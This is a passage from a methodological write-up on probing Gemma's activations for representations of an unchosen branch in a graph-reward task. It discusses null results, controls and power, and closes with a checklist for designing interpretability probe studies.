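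In the early order, the changed rules come before "slate leads to flint", so the network has already processed where flint leads when it reaches "flint" in that rule, and the key there can reflect this. The accuracy of 0.703 shows that Gemma's activations contain usable information about a branch it does not choose. It doesn't show that the last token holds a stand-in for the path, because the information may be at the word "flint". Decoders without the last token's activations did no better than 0.487 on these pairs, which suggests that the probe needed to combine those activations with the keys. But Sion trained those decoders on a mixture of late and early pairs, and they might have done better if trained on early pairs alone. The early and late results also come from different sets of families, so the gap between them doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the order.

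### What the null result allows

The result of 0.521 supports only the claim that, on graphs where Gemma chose correctly, this probe of the last token's activations at layer 40 did not detect which state continued the rejected branch. The probe could read other labels from the same activations.

The null result would be stronger if the positive controls had been closer to the target. The control at 0.756 included graphs in which the keys themselves could help. Sion later made a fairer comparison, using families where the continuation on the *chosen* branch changed but the keys stayed identical. There the probe scored 0.712, while decoders without the last token's activations scored exactly 0.50, as the proof requires. So the probe can read a continuation from the last token when the model is going to take that branch. This is the best reason to take the null result seriously, but it rests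 on 26 families that Sion selected after seeing the data.

A report of a null result should also state how large an effect the test could have missed. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, for example, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight models and asked them whether anything had changed. Together the models scored 0.5007, where 0.5 means that their answers do not separate altered from unaltered runs, and a statistical test ruled out any advantage larger than 0.0015. A model trained to make such reports scored almost 1.0 under the same procedure, and a probe could detect the alterations in the activations. By comparison, the interval for Gemma's rejected branch extends to 0.557, so an accuracy of 0.60 is unlikely but 0.55 is still possible.

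Sion decided against a sealed confirmatory test because a test of 600 families would have had only about a 35 per cent chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02. An 80 per cent chance would require roughly 1,900 families, by the usual approximation.

A more basic limit is that B is worth 2 in both worlds of a pair, so the model can choose A correctly without knowing whether flint or shale leads to the reward. The task never requires the state the probe is meant to detect. A network that computes only what it needs to answer would give the same null result, even if it could represent rejected paths when a task required it. The finding is therefore weak evidence against the view that absent states need stand-ins. A better task would make the value of B depend on the path. If marble gave a reward of 10, and passing through flint subtracted 3 and through shale 4, B would be worth 7 or 6. The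 model should still choose A, which is worth 9, but over many such graphs it could not choose reliably without working out which way B leads.

Sion lists the limits on each kind of inference in an evidence matrix. Its first two comparisons concern content, the third concerns processing, and the fourth concerns guidance.

| Comparison | What a positive result allows | Carried out on Gemma |
|---|---|---|
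| Change the rejected branch and keep the choice and other properties as fixed as possible | The signal follows the rejected branch under these conditions | Yes |
| Compare with readers that have only the text, the choice or the keys | These simpler readers do not explain the signal | Yes |
| Make the search harder and measure how the activations change | The changes fit a particular way of computing the path | No |
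| Alter the representation of a possible future and predict the effect | The representation contributes to the choice, if the alteration was selective | No |

### A checklist

The same list can be used to design a test or to judge someone else's. The most serious omission is a comparison with the text if the result is positive, and a positive control if it is negative.

1. **State the claim.** Say which state the network is supposed to represent, at which position in the text, and what result would count against it.
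2. **Make the task need the state.** Check that a model could not answer reliably without it.
3. **Attack the target with simple programs.** Try the smallest number, the last mention, label counts and elimination. If any of them finds the target, change the task.
4. **Screen the model at the difficulty of the main test.** Estimate how many of its correct answers could be lucky guesses.
5. **Change the target and hold the cues fixed.** Confirm in the saved activations, as well as in the text, that whatever should be identical is identical.
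6. **Change the cues and hold the target fixed.** The probe's answer should stay the same.
7. **Run positive controls first.** Start with something the prompt states, then use something as close to the target as possible. Set the pass mark in advance, and choose the layer by the controls.
8. **Measure what the activations add.** Give the baseline's information to both probes, and the activations to only one.
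9. **Simulate ignorance.** Run the whole analysis on probes that know nothing, including ones whose answers are linked across a pair. Then run it on networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 random versions are enough for a test at the 5 per cent level, since the smallest possible $p$-value is then $1/21$.
10. **Keep families together.** Put all variants of an item on the same side of the split between training and test, and treat the family as the unit when calculating intervals.
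11. **Seal a test set and open it once.** Label everything that comes afterwards as exploratory, however convincing it looks.
12. **Put a limit on a null result.** Decide beforehand what size of effect would matter, and report whether the data exclude it.
13. **Intervene before claiming use.** A state that a probe can read may have no effect on the answer.
14. **Report the scope.** Name the model, position, layer and type of probe, and list the explanations that the test leaves standing.
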